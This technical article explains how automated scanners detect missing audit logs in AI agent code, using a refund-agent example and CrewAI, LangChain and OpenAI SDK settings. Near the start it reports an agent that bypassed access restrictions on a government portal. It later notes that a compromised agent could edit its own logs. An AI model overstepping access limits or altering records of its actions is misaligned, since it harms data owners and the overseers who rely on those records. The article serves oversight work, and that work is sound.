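# Automated scanners for missing agent logs: what triggers a finding and how its severity is graded

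## Agents, their records and the scanners that check them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. To send an email or query a database, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to run a particular function. The surrounding software executes that function and returns the result. The model chooses its tool calls afresh on every run, so an agent's source code does not show which calls it made in a given run. Finding that out requires an audit trail, a durable record of what the agent did that is complete enough for another person to reconstruct and check its actions.

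Some security scanners now report missing logging as a flaw, much as they report exposed passwords or unsafe code. Static scanners examine an agent's code and configuration without running it, while runtime scanners examine the running agent, its events or its records. Both list their findings, each with a location, a severity and usually a suggested fix.

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) compares two incidents that show why agent records matter. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia learned of this on September 10. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff contained the agent within an hour. The delay alone does not prove that the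 Australian case lacked a log, since an unread log would cause the same delay, and a scanner for missing logs would not help with that.

### A refund agent and its tool calls

Consider an online shop that lets an agent settle refund requests. The code follows the conventions of CrewAI, a Python framework for building agents.

```python
# refund_agent.py
from crewai import Agent
from crewai.tools import tool
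from shop import orders, payments

@tool("look_up_order")
def look_up_order(order_id: str) -> dict:
    """Return one order."""
    return orders.get(order_id)

@tool("issue_refund")
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund a customer."""
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)

agent = Agent(role="Refund clerk", goal="Settle refund requests",
              backstory="Works for an online shop.", verbose=False,
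              tools=[look_up_order, issue_refund])

# image_resizer.py, an unrelated file
import logging
log = logging.getLogger(__name__)
```

The `@tool` lines make two functions available to the model. The setting `verbose=False` keeps verbose mode off, so the framework doesn't print the agent's intermediate steps. The agent also has no callbacks, which are functions that a framework runs on events such as tool calls and that developers often use to write logs. In the project, logging appears only in a file that resizes product photographs. That file calls `logging.getLogger`, which returns a logger object, but it writes no log entries because it never calls a method such as `log.info` on that object.

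Suppose a customer writes that order A17 arrived broken and asks for the 40 dollars back.

1. The framework sends the model the customer's message, the agent's instructions and a description of each tool, with its name, purpose and parameters.
2. The model returns a structured request to run `look_up_order` with the order number A17.
3. The framework reads the request and finds the matching function. Some systems put a policy check or a human approval here; the refund agent has neither.
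4. The framework runs the function, which queries the shop's order database.
5. The framework adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.
6. The model requests `issue_refund` with A17 and 40, the framework runs that function in the same way, and the payment provider moves the money. The model then writes a reply to the customer.

A useful record links the steps of this chain. The blog post *Agent Audit Log Design* recommends using a single identifier from the model's inference through approval to the result. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a session log with one event before each tool call, containing the arguments, and another after it, containing the result or a fingerprint of the affected files. Both events carry the same call identifier. If the second event is missing, an investigator still knows that a call began and can ask whether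 someone refused it, the function crashed, or the logging failed.

### Four places to write a record

The most obvious place to log a refund is the tool itself. A developer could add lines to `issue_refund` before and after the payment to record the exact order number, amount and return value. These lines would miss any request that a policy check refused, because the function never ran. Each tool also needs its own logging code, and whoever adds a third tool may forget to include it.

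A framework callback avoids the repetition because one function can cover every tool the framework runs, but what it records still depends on the person who wrote it. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, the developer Velida describes a health-data assistant whose middleware (code wrapped around each agent run) saves the conversation and the tools called in each turn. The published code saves only the tools' names. If the same code were used with the refund agent, it would record that `issue_refund` ran, but the order and amount would be saved only if the agent mentioned them in its reply.

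The gateway, a server through which the agent's traffic passes, is further out. Kainan and Hershman point out that a proxy on that path records model and tool calls even if the agent's own software emits no events. The proxy cannot record functions that run entirely inside the agent's process.

The last source of records is the system the agent acts on. The payment provider keeps its own account of refunds, and Velida switches on a database's diagnostic logs for the same purpose. These records exist even if the agent is badly written. They may contain little information about who was responsible, though, because shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make it hard to attribute an action to an agent, as Goli warns. The shop might see that 40 dollars was refunded under its usual credential but be unable to tell whether the agent or a clerk issued the refund.

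Kainan and Hershman propose keeping session logs out of the agent's reach, because a compromised agent can influence the software that runs the model and its tools, and a log that the agent can edit is not reliable evidence of what it did. Their paper describes a design and reports no results from operation, but this reasoning does not depend on such results.

### From console output to an audit trail

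Console output is text that a program prints to a terminal. It is usually lost when the window closes or the container is removed, unless other software captures it. Application logs are more orderly because a logging library adds the time and a level such as "warning" to each entry, then sends it to a file or a log service. Developers write these entries mostly to find faults in code. A trace is a structured, nested record of one agent run, covering its model calls, tool calls and handoffs to other agents. In a trace of the refund run, the payment would appear under the run that caused it, after the order lookup. Operators often keep traces for a short time or keep only a sample, which is enough to find slow steps but not to resolve a customer dispute six months later.

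Any of these can feed an audit trail. Whether the result deserves the name depends on its contents and on who can alter it.

Published guidance largely agrees on the core contents of a log entry. GitHub's *Agent Safety* calls for the time, the agent's identifier, the tool's name, the decision to allow or deny the call, and the policy behind that decision. It omits the call's arguments, which matter most for a refund. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires fields for the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a trust level, but it is an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no standing as a standard. A sufficient entry for the refund example would combine elements of both lists with the arguments. It would record that at a certain time the refund agent, acting on a certain customer's message, requested a refund of 40 dollars on order A17, that a named policy allowed it, and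 that the payment succeeded.

The sources disagree about whether logs should include prompts and reasoning. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* includes both. Pillar Security's *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* describes an agent whose tool calls are logged but whose reasoning is not, so an investigation cannot establish why it used a sensitive tool. GitHub instead tells developers to log decisions and metadata but leave out user content. Privacy is a real concern, since a complete transcript from a refund desk also contains customers' personal details. Goli has a narrower and probably more practical way to explain an agent's actions, which is to have a policy layer separate from the model record each authorization decision, with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. A scanner's maker has to choose one of these definitions of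 a complete log before the scanner can report that a log is incomplete.

Then there is custody. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* calls for audit trails that nobody can change unnoticed, with defined retention periods. Velida concedes that the health assistant falls short here, because administrators can modify both its application logs and its stored conversations. Sharif's remedy is hash chaining. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

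hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, SHA-256 in Sharif's draft. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so a check against the original hashes exposes the edit. Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent, so a check won't detect the deletion unless someone holds the latest hash elsewhere. Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the record and that it has not been altered since, but not that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

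Much of an agent's record-keeping happens outside its code. Agent Mesh, a framework from the company Solace, emits a structured event for each security-relevant action, including the outcome of tool execution. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, Agent Mesh has no audit database or retention engine, and operators send the events to a log service of their choice. One company could therefore keep its audit trail for years while another running identical code discards it.

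### The standards that rules cite

Scanner rules usually refer to a public catalogue so that users can compare findings across tools. For missing logs, the natural entry is CWE-778, "Insufficient Logging", in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. CWE-778 covers a product that fails to record a security-critical event or records it without important details. It lists the consequence as the loss of a trail for forensic analysis. The entry dates from 2009, many years before AI agents, but its definition fits them well, since a refund is an event that the shop would want on record.

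MITRE's examples differ in how easily a program could find them. In two of them, the fault is visible in the text. One is a configuration file that sets two audit levels to "None", and the other is a cloud storage command that logs deletions but not reads or writes. In the third, a login routine retries after a failed attempt without recording the failure, so a program would have to detect that a logging statement is missing.

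The second common reference comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list these categories, numbered ASI01 to ASI10:

- ASI01: agent goal hijack
- ASI02: tool misuse
- ASI03: identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04: agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05: unexpected code execution
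- ASI06: memory and context poisoning
- ASI07: insecure inter-agent communication
- ASI08: cascading failures
- ASI09: human-agent trust exploitation
- ASI10: rogue agents

None of the ten is devoted to logging, although the documentation for *require-audit-logging*, a rule for the JavaScript checker ESLint, mistakenly gives ASI10 the title "Logging & Monitoring". The mistake may come from OWASP's separate list for web applications, whose 2025 edition has a category for logging and alerting failures that includes CWE-778. A scanner can still defensibly link missing logs to ASI10, which concerns rogue agents, because OWASP's advice on them, as quoted by Velida, includes keeping "comprehensive, immutable and signed audit logs" of agent actions and tool calls. On that reading, a missing log is a missing defence against rogue agents, and it would be wrong to report it as evidence that an agent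 has gone rogue.

OWASP's third relevant document, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), is more specific. It contains 191 testable requirements at three levels. OWASP describes level 1 as the baseline for every AI system and level 2 as the standard for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, so a refund agent belongs at level 2 at least. Chapter 12 of version 1.0 covers monitoring and logging, so a rule about agent logs may cite a number such as 12.1.1 or 12.4.2.

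These numbers can depend on the version. In a draft from before version 1.0, available in a partly Japanese edition as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, logging was chapter 13. Requirement 13.1.1, at level 1, called for a log of AI interactions with metadata such as time, user, session and model version, but by default without the text of prompts or responses. Protecting logs against tampering was a level 2 requirement. Requirement 13.4.2 covered tracking success and failure rates by type and cause of error, which would not show, for example, who received a refund.

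The matching positions do not establish that 12.1.1 and 12.4.2 kept that wording in version 1.0, because requirements were renumbered. In June 2026, *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (RicoKomenda, 2026) gathered twelve scattered logging requirements into chapter C12. The requirement closest to the refund agent's case, an audit record of an agent's identity, scope, authorization decisions, parameters and outcomes, moved from C9.4.3 to C12.6.5. In version 1.0, C9.4.3 is a requirement about rotating agents' credentials. OWASP advises authors to put the version before the number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. If a finding cites only "12.4.2", its reader can't be sure which requirement the agent failed.

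### How a rule reports something missing

A scanner rule has a trigger pattern, which is the condition in code, configuration or events that produces a finding. It also has a scope, which is the component it applies to, such as a tool, an agent or a whole repository. Most rules also suggest a fix. Severity is how bad the problem is if the finding is correct, and confidence is how likely the finding is to be correct. The ESLint rule, for example, triggers on a call to an AI software kit with no logging statement before it. It has low severity and is off by default, even in the strict configuration.

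Rules of this sort are called absence rules because they report that something expected is missing. They are harder to get right than rules that match dangerous code. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner with a rule of the second kind, which checks for tool functions that pass their input to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. The scanner marks the function's parameter as untrusted, follows it through assignments, and reports a finding if it reaches `eval`. All the evidence is within one function, so a developer can read the code and judge whether the finding is correct.

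A scanner may be able to read only some of the places where a record of `issue_refund` could originate. A rule for dangerous code reports a finding when something in those readable places matches its pattern. It can miss flaws elsewhere, but its findings still rest on visible code. An absence rule reports a finding when none of the readable places contains logging, so it can report a gap that does not exist if the logging is somewhere the scanner cannot read.

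For the refund agent, S is large. The record could come from the body of `issue_refund`, from `payments.refund` in another package, from a wrapper around the function, or from a callback that a start-up script registers. It could also come from tracing that an environment variable switches on, from the gateway, or from the payment provider. A static scanner that reads the repository may find the first few but usually can't find the rest. It must also recognise logging code, and a company's own `record_event` function looks like any other function. The position of the logging code also matters, because an entry written only after a successful payment leaves failed refunds unrecorded, as in MITRE's login example.

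MITRE rates automated static analysis as highly effective at finding CWE-778, but it describes the method as connecting sources of input to the sinks where that input does harm, as in the `eval` check. A missing log entry has no sink, so the rating is little evidence of how well static analysis works for rules that look for missing entries.

A scanner's maker can reduce false alarms by accepting weaker evidence of logging, but the scanner will then miss more problems. A rule that triggers on `verbose=False` flags the refund agent. A rule that requires a logging call inside each tool flags both `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`. A rule that accepts any use of Python's logging library anywhere in the project flags nothing, because one line in the image resizer uses that library.

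## Verbose flags and tracing switches

A rule that triggers on `verbose=False` treats that setting as a sign that records are missing. How reliable that sign is depends on what the setting does, and agent frameworks usually have other settings that affect logging more.

### What each switch does

LangChain is a framework for applications that use language models, and its `AgentExecutor` class runs an agent's loop of model calls and tool calls. Setting the class's `verbose` argument to True prints "some intermediate logs" to the console, according to LangChain's *verbose*, which doesn't mention saving them. If a developer omits the argument, `AgentExecutor` uses a global value, which is False by default in LangChain 0.2 and which any part of the program can change by calling `set_verbose`. The `return_intermediate_steps` argument is also False by default. LangChain's *Intermediate Steps* explains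 that turning it on adds a list of actions and observations, in effect each tool request and its result, to the agent's answer. The argument doesn't store this list, but the program can.

CrewAI has one verbose flag on the agent and another on the crew, a group of agents that works through a set of tasks. Both are `False` by default, and CrewAI presents the agent's flag as a debugging aid. According to CrewAI's *Crews*, saving the logs requires a separate setting, `output_log_file`, which is `None` unless the developer supplies `True` or a file name. The crew also has a `tracing` setting. `True` always enables tracing, `False` always disables it, and with `None`, the default, the environment or the user's settings determine whether it is on. With tracing on, a developer with an account can see on CrewAI's online platform which tools an agent called and what they returned.

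The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, starts from the opposite default. In OpenAI's *Tracing*, tracing is on from the start. Each trace consists of spans, which are records of single operations with a start and an end time, and the span for a function call stores its inputs and outputs. Developers can turn tracing off in three ways:

- The environment variable `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1` turns it off for the whole program from outside the code.
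- The call `set_tracing_disabled(True)` does the same from inside the code.
- The argument `tracing_disabled=True` in a `RunConfig` object turns it off for one run. OpenAI's *Run Config* gives its default as False.

The SDK also has ordinary debug logs, but OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK* explains that only warnings and errors reach the console until the program calls `enable_verbose_stdout_logging()`.

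| Setting | Default | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain `verbose` | global value, normally False | console |
| LangChain `return_intermediate_steps` | False | the calling program |
| CrewAI `verbose`, on agent or crew | False | console |
| CrewAI `output_log_file` | None | a text or JSON file |
| CrewAI `tracing` | None (inherited) | CrewAI's platform |
| OpenAI tracing | on | OpenAI's servers, or a destination the developer chooses |
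| OpenAI verbose logging | off | console |

A scanner cannot safely apply these defaults to derived frameworks. Alias Robotics' *Tracing*, a guide to a framework derived from OpenAI's SDK, repeats the statement that tracing is on by default, but below a warning that the feature is disabled during a rewrite. A rule that relied on OpenAI's default would wrongly count an agent built on this framework as having a record.

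### Published rule lists

Trustabl, a static scanner for agent code, publishes its rules by framework. As of June 2026, its *CrewAI policy index* (14 rules) and *LangChain / LangGraph policy index* (15 rules) contain no rule about verbose mode or any other form of logging. A web search finds no `verbose=False` rule from another scanner, so the pattern has no known identifier, severity or official scope. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, because a search engine may not index every rule list. Trustabl does have a rule about default tracing in OpenAI's SDK, and Warden, another scanner, has one about callbacks.

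Two of Trustabl's rules suggest how a verbose rule might look. CREW-101 reports a CrewAI agent that enables built-in code execution, with high severity and a confidence of 0.90. LC-102 reports an `AgentExecutor` with no explicit `max_iterations` limit, with low severity and a confidence of 0.60. A verbose rule modeled on CREW-101 would report code that sets `verbose=False`, and one modeled on LC-102 would report code that omits the argument.

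### Matching the flag on a syntax tree

A syntax tree is the structured form of source code that a scanner searches instead of raw text. For the refund agent, the relevant part looks roughly like this:

```text
Call
├── function: Agent
└── keyword arguments
    ├── role: "Refund clerk"
    ├── verbose: False
    └── tools: [look_up_order, issue_refund]
```

Searching the tree avoids some simple mistakes. The words `verbose=False` in a comment don't match, and it makes no difference whether the developer spread the call over several lines. A basic matcher in Python needs only a few steps:

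```python
import ast

def check_verbose(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if not (isinstance(node, ast.Call)
                and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name)
                and node.func.id == "Agent"):
            continue
        settings = {k.arg: k.value for k in node.keywords}
        value = settings.get("verbose")
        if isinstance(value, ast.Constant):
            print(node.lineno, "on" if value.value else "off")
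        elif value is None and None not in settings:
            print(node.lineno, "omitted")
        else:
            print(node.lineno, "unknown")
```

The function parses the file, visits every call to something named `Agent`, and collects its named arguments. If `verbose` has a fixed value, the function prints the line number with "on" or "off". It prints `16 off` for `refund_agent.py`. It prints "unknown" if the value is an expression, or if the developer uses `Agent(**options)` to pass a dictionary of settings, which may contain `verbose`.

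The name `Agent` alone can't identify a CrewAI agent, because OpenAI's SDK has a class with the same name. That SDK doesn't set verbose output on the agent, so this matcher would print "omitted" for every OpenAI agent in a project. A usable version has to follow the imports to confirm that `Agent` comes from `crewai`.

An explicit `False` is the easiest case, but the value can also be a number. A sample crew from the security company SPLX sets `verbose=2`, so a matcher should handle numbers and treat 0 as off. The function above does this because Python treats 0 as false.

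In CrewAI, omitting the `verbose` argument has the same effect as setting it to `False`. If a rule ignored omissions, a developer could remove the finding by deleting `verbose=False`, without changing how the agent behaves. In LangChain, when the argument is omitted, the scanner must search the rest of the program for a call to `set_verbose` before it can determine whether verbose output is on.

Some developers set the flag from an environment variable, for example with `verbose=os.getenv("AGENT_DEBUG") == "1"`. The syntax tree then contains a comparison rather than a fixed value, and the result may differ between the test server and production. Guessing the value from a nearby settings file is risky. With `bool(os.getenv("VERBOSE"))`, setting the variable to "false" turns verbose mode on, because Python treats any non-empty string as true. "Unknown" is the accurate result unless the scanner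 can read the production settings and evaluate the expression.

A crew's setting can also override the agent's, but only in one direction. An error report in Bhanu_Rawal's thread *CrewAI : maximum recursion depth exceeded* includes the relevant lines of CrewAI 0.126.0. Before printing the start of a task, the code evaluates this condition:

prints = agent.verbose or crew.verbose

A crew with `verbose=True` therefore makes the refund agent print even when the agent has `verbose=False`, while a crew with `verbose=False` cannot silence an agent whose flag is on. The error report covers only that kind of output in one version, but it means that a matcher that checks only the agent's flag can be wrong about what appears on the console. The crew may be in another file, so the scanner also has to work out which agents belong to which crew.

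CrewAI now recommends that new projects define agents and crews in JSONC, a variant of JSON that allows comments and trailing commas. According to CrewAI's *에이전트*, the Korean edition of its guide to agents, `verbose` can appear at the top level of an agent's file or inside a `settings` block. A scanner that reads only Python would miss the flag in these projects, and one with an ordinary JSON parser might fail on the file because strict parsers reject comments and trailing commas.

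### From the flag to the audit trail

Even with perfect matching, a check for verbose mode can detect only whether the framework prints its steps. The rule flags any agent with verbose mode off as lacking an audit trail, which is wrong for OpenAI's SDK. By default, the SDK has verbose logging off but traces every function call with its inputs and outputs.

If a shop puts its refund agent in a crew with `tracing=True`, CrewAI records the agent's tool use even though the agent's own verbose flag stays at False. The shop can also turn tracing on without changing the code by setting `CREWAI_TRACING_ENABLED=true`, which CrewAI documents as a switch for all crews. Datadog, a monitoring company, similarly lets an operator turn on tracing by starting the program with the command `ddtrace-run` and a few environment variables. With either the CrewAI variable or `ddtrace-run`, the source code is identical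 to that of an agent with no tracing.

Tracing may leave gaps even when it is on. MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking machine-learning work, traces CrewAI after a single call to `mlflow.crewai.autolog()`. Databricks' *Tracing CrewAI* lists tasks, model calls, memory operations and errors among the contents of a trace, but not tool calls, and a comment in an older version of MLflow's code said that it did not record them. For OpenAI's SDK, Databricks' *Tracing OpenAI Agents* lists function calls with their inputs and outputs. An investigator at the shop could probably still reconstruct a refund from the CrewAI trace, since the request is in one model response and the result is in the next prompt. That would not work for asynchronous runs, in which a program starts a task and continues with other work, because the CrewAI integration does not support them, according to Databricks. CrewAI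 recommends asynchronous methods for handling many runs at once, so a busy shop that followed this advice could lose its traces even with the `autolog()` line still in its code.

A rule that accepted `verbose=True` as evidence of logging could also make the opposite error and pass an agent whose records are lost. Suppose the shop sets `verbose=True` and runs the agent on a server in a container, an isolated package that holds the program. The refund request and its result appear in the console output, which may not last. ForgeRock's *Agent Debug Level*, which covers an unrelated access-control product, warns that some containers don't capture console output and that critical errors "can disappear forever".

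Saving CrewAI's logs to a file may not be enough either. In the forum thread *Tool input and output logging*, a user of version 0.83.0 saw tool inputs and outputs on the console but could not find them in the file set by `output_log_file`. Later versions may behave differently, so a scanner's maker would have to test the current one before counting that setting as a record of tool calls. Theory Delta, an anonymous site, makes the more serious claim that CrewAI's verbose output can show tools running when none ran. Without better evidence, this is only a reason for caution, but the shop could check for it by comparing the output with the payment provider's own list of refunds.

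Because False is the default, the flag would carry little information even if it had some connection with missing records. Suppose half of all agents lack an audit trail, 90% of those have verbose mode off, and 80% of the agents with an audit trail have it off too. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect. Among agents with the flag off, the share without an audit trail is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

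The finding raises the estimate from 50% to 53%, though the true effect could be negative. An old LangChain debugging guide suggested printing steps for prototypes and recommended a tracing platform for production applications. Teams that follow such advice have the best records and little reason to keep verbose mode on.

The verbose flag is useful evidence when console output is the only source of records. If the hosting platform forwards console output to a log service and the agent has no other logging, turning verbose mode off removes the description of each tool call from that service. A change from True to False in a deployed agent is also worth questioning in code review, because somebody may have relied on the output. The OpenAI switch is stronger evidence than either of these. Setting `tracing_disabled=True` turns off a record that would otherwise exist, and any custom destination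 for traces receives nothing from that run. The agent may still log inside its tools, so the finding needs further investigation.

### Why developers switch records off

Privacy is the most obvious reason to turn tracing off, since OpenAI's traces contain customers' messages and refund details by default. The shop could instead set `trace_include_sensitive_data=False` in OpenAI's SDK, which keeps the spans but leaves out these contents. It could then see that `issue_refund` ran, and when, but not which order it refunded or how much it paid. A rule that checks only whether tracing is on would accept this record, even though the record could not settle a dispute about a refund.

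The SDK sends traces to OpenAI by default, and some companies may object to that more than to the tracing itself. A developer can call `set_trace_processors()` to send the traces to the company's own systems instead. A scanner that recognised only OpenAI's servers as a destination would wrongly report this setup as a logging gap.

OpenAI states that tracing is unavailable to organisations that use its API under its zero-data-retention policy. These organisations can't follow a finding's advice to enable tracing, so they would need to write the record elsewhere, for example in the tool itself.

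NHIMG, a training provider, notes that fuller audit logging adds to the work of storing and linking records. For agents that make thousands of low-value calls, it suggests logging the metadata of every decision but only a sample of the contents, or a redacted version, unless something goes wrong. That might suit `look_up_order`, but it would be a poor fit for `issue_refund`, because any refund can lead to a dispute and the shop cannot know in advance which one will.

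### What to check alongside the flag

A better rule would use the verbose flag as one input and base its finding on whether it can locate a stored record of tool calls. For a CrewAI project, it could proceed as follows:

1. Combine the flags on the agent and its crew to determine what reaches the console, then look in the deployment files for anything that captures console output.
2. Look for settings and code that can produce a stored record, such as `output_log_file`, `tracing`, an `autolog()` call, or a function in `step_callback`, which CrewAI runs after each step of an agent. CrewAI also emits an event when an agent uses a tool, and a developer can register a function that writes it down.
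3. Read the launch commands and environment files for switches such as `CREWAI_TRACING_ENABLED` and `ddtrace-run`.
4. Check whether the record includes each tool's name, arguments and result, and whether it covers the way the program starts its runs.

For OpenAI's SDK, the second and third steps would look for the three off switches and for replaced destinations, and the fourth would include `trace_include_sensitive_data`. The scanner should attach the finding to the run or the whole program, because these switches apply at those levels. For CrewAI, it should attach the finding to the crew, which holds both the `tracing` and `output_log_file` settings.

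The result should distinguish a missing record from a setting the scanner can't read. The refund agent has no callbacks, and its project has no useful logging code. If its crew sets neither `tracing` nor `output_log_file`, that doesn't prove there is no trace, because tracing depends on the environment. The scanner could report that it found no stored record in the code and prompt the developer to confirm the production setting. An explicit `tracing=False` would justify higher confidence because it keeps CrewAI's own tracing off regardless of the environment, though external tracing such as Datadog's would still be possible.

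The suggested fix matters as much as the trigger. If the suggested fix is to set `verbose=True`, the shop's developer can clear the finding in seconds without saving a record of any refund. Storing each call's arguments and result takes longer, but it addresses the gap described in the finding.

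## Scanners that look for a logging call near the agent code

If no framework setting stores a record, a developer has to write the logging code, and a scanner can search for it. The simplest search covers only the code around the agent, such as the lines before a model call or the file that imports the framework. An ESLint rule does this for TypeScript, and the scanner Warden does it mainly for Python.

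### The ESLint rule for the Vercel AI SDK

The Vercel AI SDK is a TypeScript toolkit for applications that use language models. Its function `generateText` sends a prompt to a model and returns the whole answer, while `streamText` returns the answer piece by piece. Both accept a set of tools, which the SDK runs when the model requests them. The rule *require-audit-logging*, part of an ESLint plugin by the security engineer Ofri Peretz, reports a call to either function if no logging statement precedes it. A TypeScript version of the refund agent might contain this code:

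```typescript
async function settleRefund(message: string) {
  console.log("Refund agent started");
  return generateText({
    model,
    prompt: message,
    tools: { lookUpOrder, issueRefund },
    maxSteps: 5,
  });
}
```

The rule reports the `generateText` call only when the `console.log` line is missing. It checks model calls rather than individual tools, so an agent with twenty tools behind one `generateText` call gets at most one finding. The documentation doesn't specify how far before the call the logging statement can be. The rule skips test files by default. It can't check the Python refund agent because ESLint doesn't read Python.

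The rule's page gives it a severity of LOW, maps it to CWE-778 and lists "CVSS 4.0". CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates flaws from 0 to 10 but also has a version 4.0, so the entry could be a score or a version number. It must be a score, because the CVSS column in the plugin's overview, ESLint Interlace's *eslint-plugin-vercel-ai-security*, runs from 4.0 to 9.8 across the 19 rules. However, a score of 4.0 is at the bottom of the CVSS medium band, which conflicts with the LOW rating. A sample message on the rule's page gives a different score, 5.3, and a severity of MEDIUM. That message contains only generic advice on the fix, so it may be a template and not the rule's real output.

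It is unclear whether the rule is off in the strict configuration. The rule's page lists it as off in both the recommended and strict configurations. The overview also lists it as off in recommended, but describes strict as 17 errors and 2 warnings, which accounts for all 19 rules. ESLint Interlace's *Changelog* likewise describes strict as having every rule enabled. A team that wants the check should turn it on by name rather than rely on either configuration.

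The plugin gives OWASP's category ASI10 the wrong title, "Logging & Monitoring", which probably comes from Peretz's version of the list. In *The AI Security Protocol*, Peretz calls ASI10 "Insufficient Logging" and describes OWASP as still drafting its categories. In the published list, ASI10 is Rogue Agents, which *OWASP Top 10 Agentic* explains as a loss of control or emergent unsafe behaviour that takes an agent outside its guardrails. The plugin makes a similar mistake with ASI06. Its overview calls that category "Memory Corruption" and excludes it because JavaScript prevents that fault, but OWASP's ASI06 is about poisoning an agent's memory and context.

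The changelog dates the ASI10 mapping to December 13, 2024, almost a year before OWASP (2025) released the list on December 10, 2025. The changelog's year may be a mistake, since the posts in *Hardening AI Agents* (Peretz, 2025) are from December 2025. Either way, a security team that filtered its findings by ASI10 to look for rogue agents would collect unlogged model calls, so the CWE number is the safer label. The sample message also carries the tag A09, and Peretz explains in *Your Vercel AI SDK App vs the OWASP LLM Top 10* that such tags refer to OWASP's older list for web applications.

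ESLint Interlace reports 200 tests, covering more than 98% of its lines, as evidence that the plugin works. The tests show that the rules behave as expected on the author's test cases, but not how often a finding is correct in a real project.

### Warden's findings and points

WhiteFin's *Warden* is an open-source scanner with a much wider scope. It parses Python into a syntax tree, matches text patterns in JavaScript, and also examines configuration and deployment files. It scores a project on 17 dimensions, such as tool inventory, credential management and prompt security. These are worth 235 points in total, which Warden scales to 100. It rates a project "governed" if it scores at least 80, "partial" if at least 60, "at risk" if at least 33, and "ungoverned" if lower.

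Most checks on logging fall under Log Hygiene, dimension D5, which is worth 10 points. The checks for framework callbacks fall under Framework Coverage, D6, which is worth 5. Warden's published reports contain these findings:

| Finding | Severity | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| No audit logging for tool calls | CRITICAL | D5 |
| Possible personal data in a log line | HIGH | D5 |
| C# agent class without `ILogger` | HIGH | D5 |
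| LangChain without `CallbackManager` | HIGH | D6 |
| LlamaIndex without `callback_manager` | MEDIUM | D6 |
| `print()` in place of structured logging | MEDIUM | D5 |
| No log retention policy | MEDIUM | D5 |

Severity depends partly on the framework. In its report on LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, Warden grades a missing callback manager as MEDIUM for LlamaIndex and HIGH for LangChain, though the gap is much the same. It also flags LlamaIndex's own core package for not using LlamaIndex's callback manager.

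Points follow a separate calculation. A generic pattern such as `import logging` earns 1 point, and a specific one such as `audit_log_tamper_proof` earns 3. Each CRITICAL finding deducts 2 points, up to 60% of what the project has earned. WhiteFin concedes that Warden detects patterns and not enforcement, so a promising name can earn points whether or not the log behind it is tamper-proof. Logging also has little weight in the total. Losing all 10 points for Log Hygiene lowers the final score by

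10 / 235 × 100 ≈ 4.3

A project could therefore lose every point in that dimension and still count as "governed".

Warden's (2026) report on 474 Python files from Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, gives the project 18 out of 100. Eight HIGH findings concern LangChain used without a CallbackManager, the LangChain object that passes events such as the start of a tool call to the developer's functions. Six of the eight point to a line between 5 and 17, where Python files usually have their imports, so the check probably flags files that import LangChain but have no callback manager. But another finding in the report, about model names, cites a Langflow file called `services/tracing/native_callback.py`, so the project evidently has callback code for tracing. A file-by-file search can't determine whether that code covers the eight flagged files.

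All 19 of Langflow's `print()` findings are in database migration scripts, which change the structure of a database when a new version is installed. Replacing `print()` there with structured logging might help whoever runs the upgrade, but it would not record any more of an agent's tool calls.

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for applications with several agents, scores lower. Its core package, autogen-core, gets 15 of the 235 points in Warden (2026), or 6 out of 100. One of the 44 CRITICAL findings is "No audit logging for tool calls detected". The finding lists no file, so it applies to the whole package, and the suggested fix is to add audit logging for all tool and agent executions. A developer can't tell from this which code Warden scanned or what logging would have passed.

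The Python refund agent would probably get the same CRITICAL finding. Autogen-core got it despite containing ordinary log statements, six of which Warden flags for other reasons. The line `import logging` in the image resizer is therefore unlikely to prevent the finding, though it may earn a point. The checks for LangChain, `print()` and personal data match nothing in the refund project. Warden would probably also flag the CrewAI agent for having no guardrail and no iteration limit, as it does for two CrewAI examples in Langflow, but neither finding concerns logs.

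### What a low score means for a library

According to Warden's gallery of eleven scanned projects, the scores describe a framework's own source code, not the applications built on it. Autogen-core's score of 6 out of 100 therefore shouldn't be read as a warning against deploying agents built with AutoGen. The distinction matters for logging because some findings concern things that only the operator can supply, such as the retention policy that autogen-core lacks. A company could build an agent on autogen-core and keep excellent records, and the library's score would still be 6.

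A low score for a deployed application would be more informative, because its repository may contain the logging configuration. But Warden reads only local files and gives no points for controls it can't detect, so an application that sends its events to a gateway another team controls would score as if it had no logging.

The gallery gives reason to doubt the scale. Ten of its eleven frameworks are graded "ungoverned" and none "at risk", although its introduction says most fall in the "at risk" or "partial" range. The exception is VigIA Orchestrator, a C# project with 61 points, for which Warden (2026) lists zero files scanned. Its report does contain a finding about C# classes, so the file counter may omit that language. The score also doesn't track the number of findings. According to Warden, CrewAI has 2,171 findings and scores 19, whereas autogen-core has 170 and scores 6.

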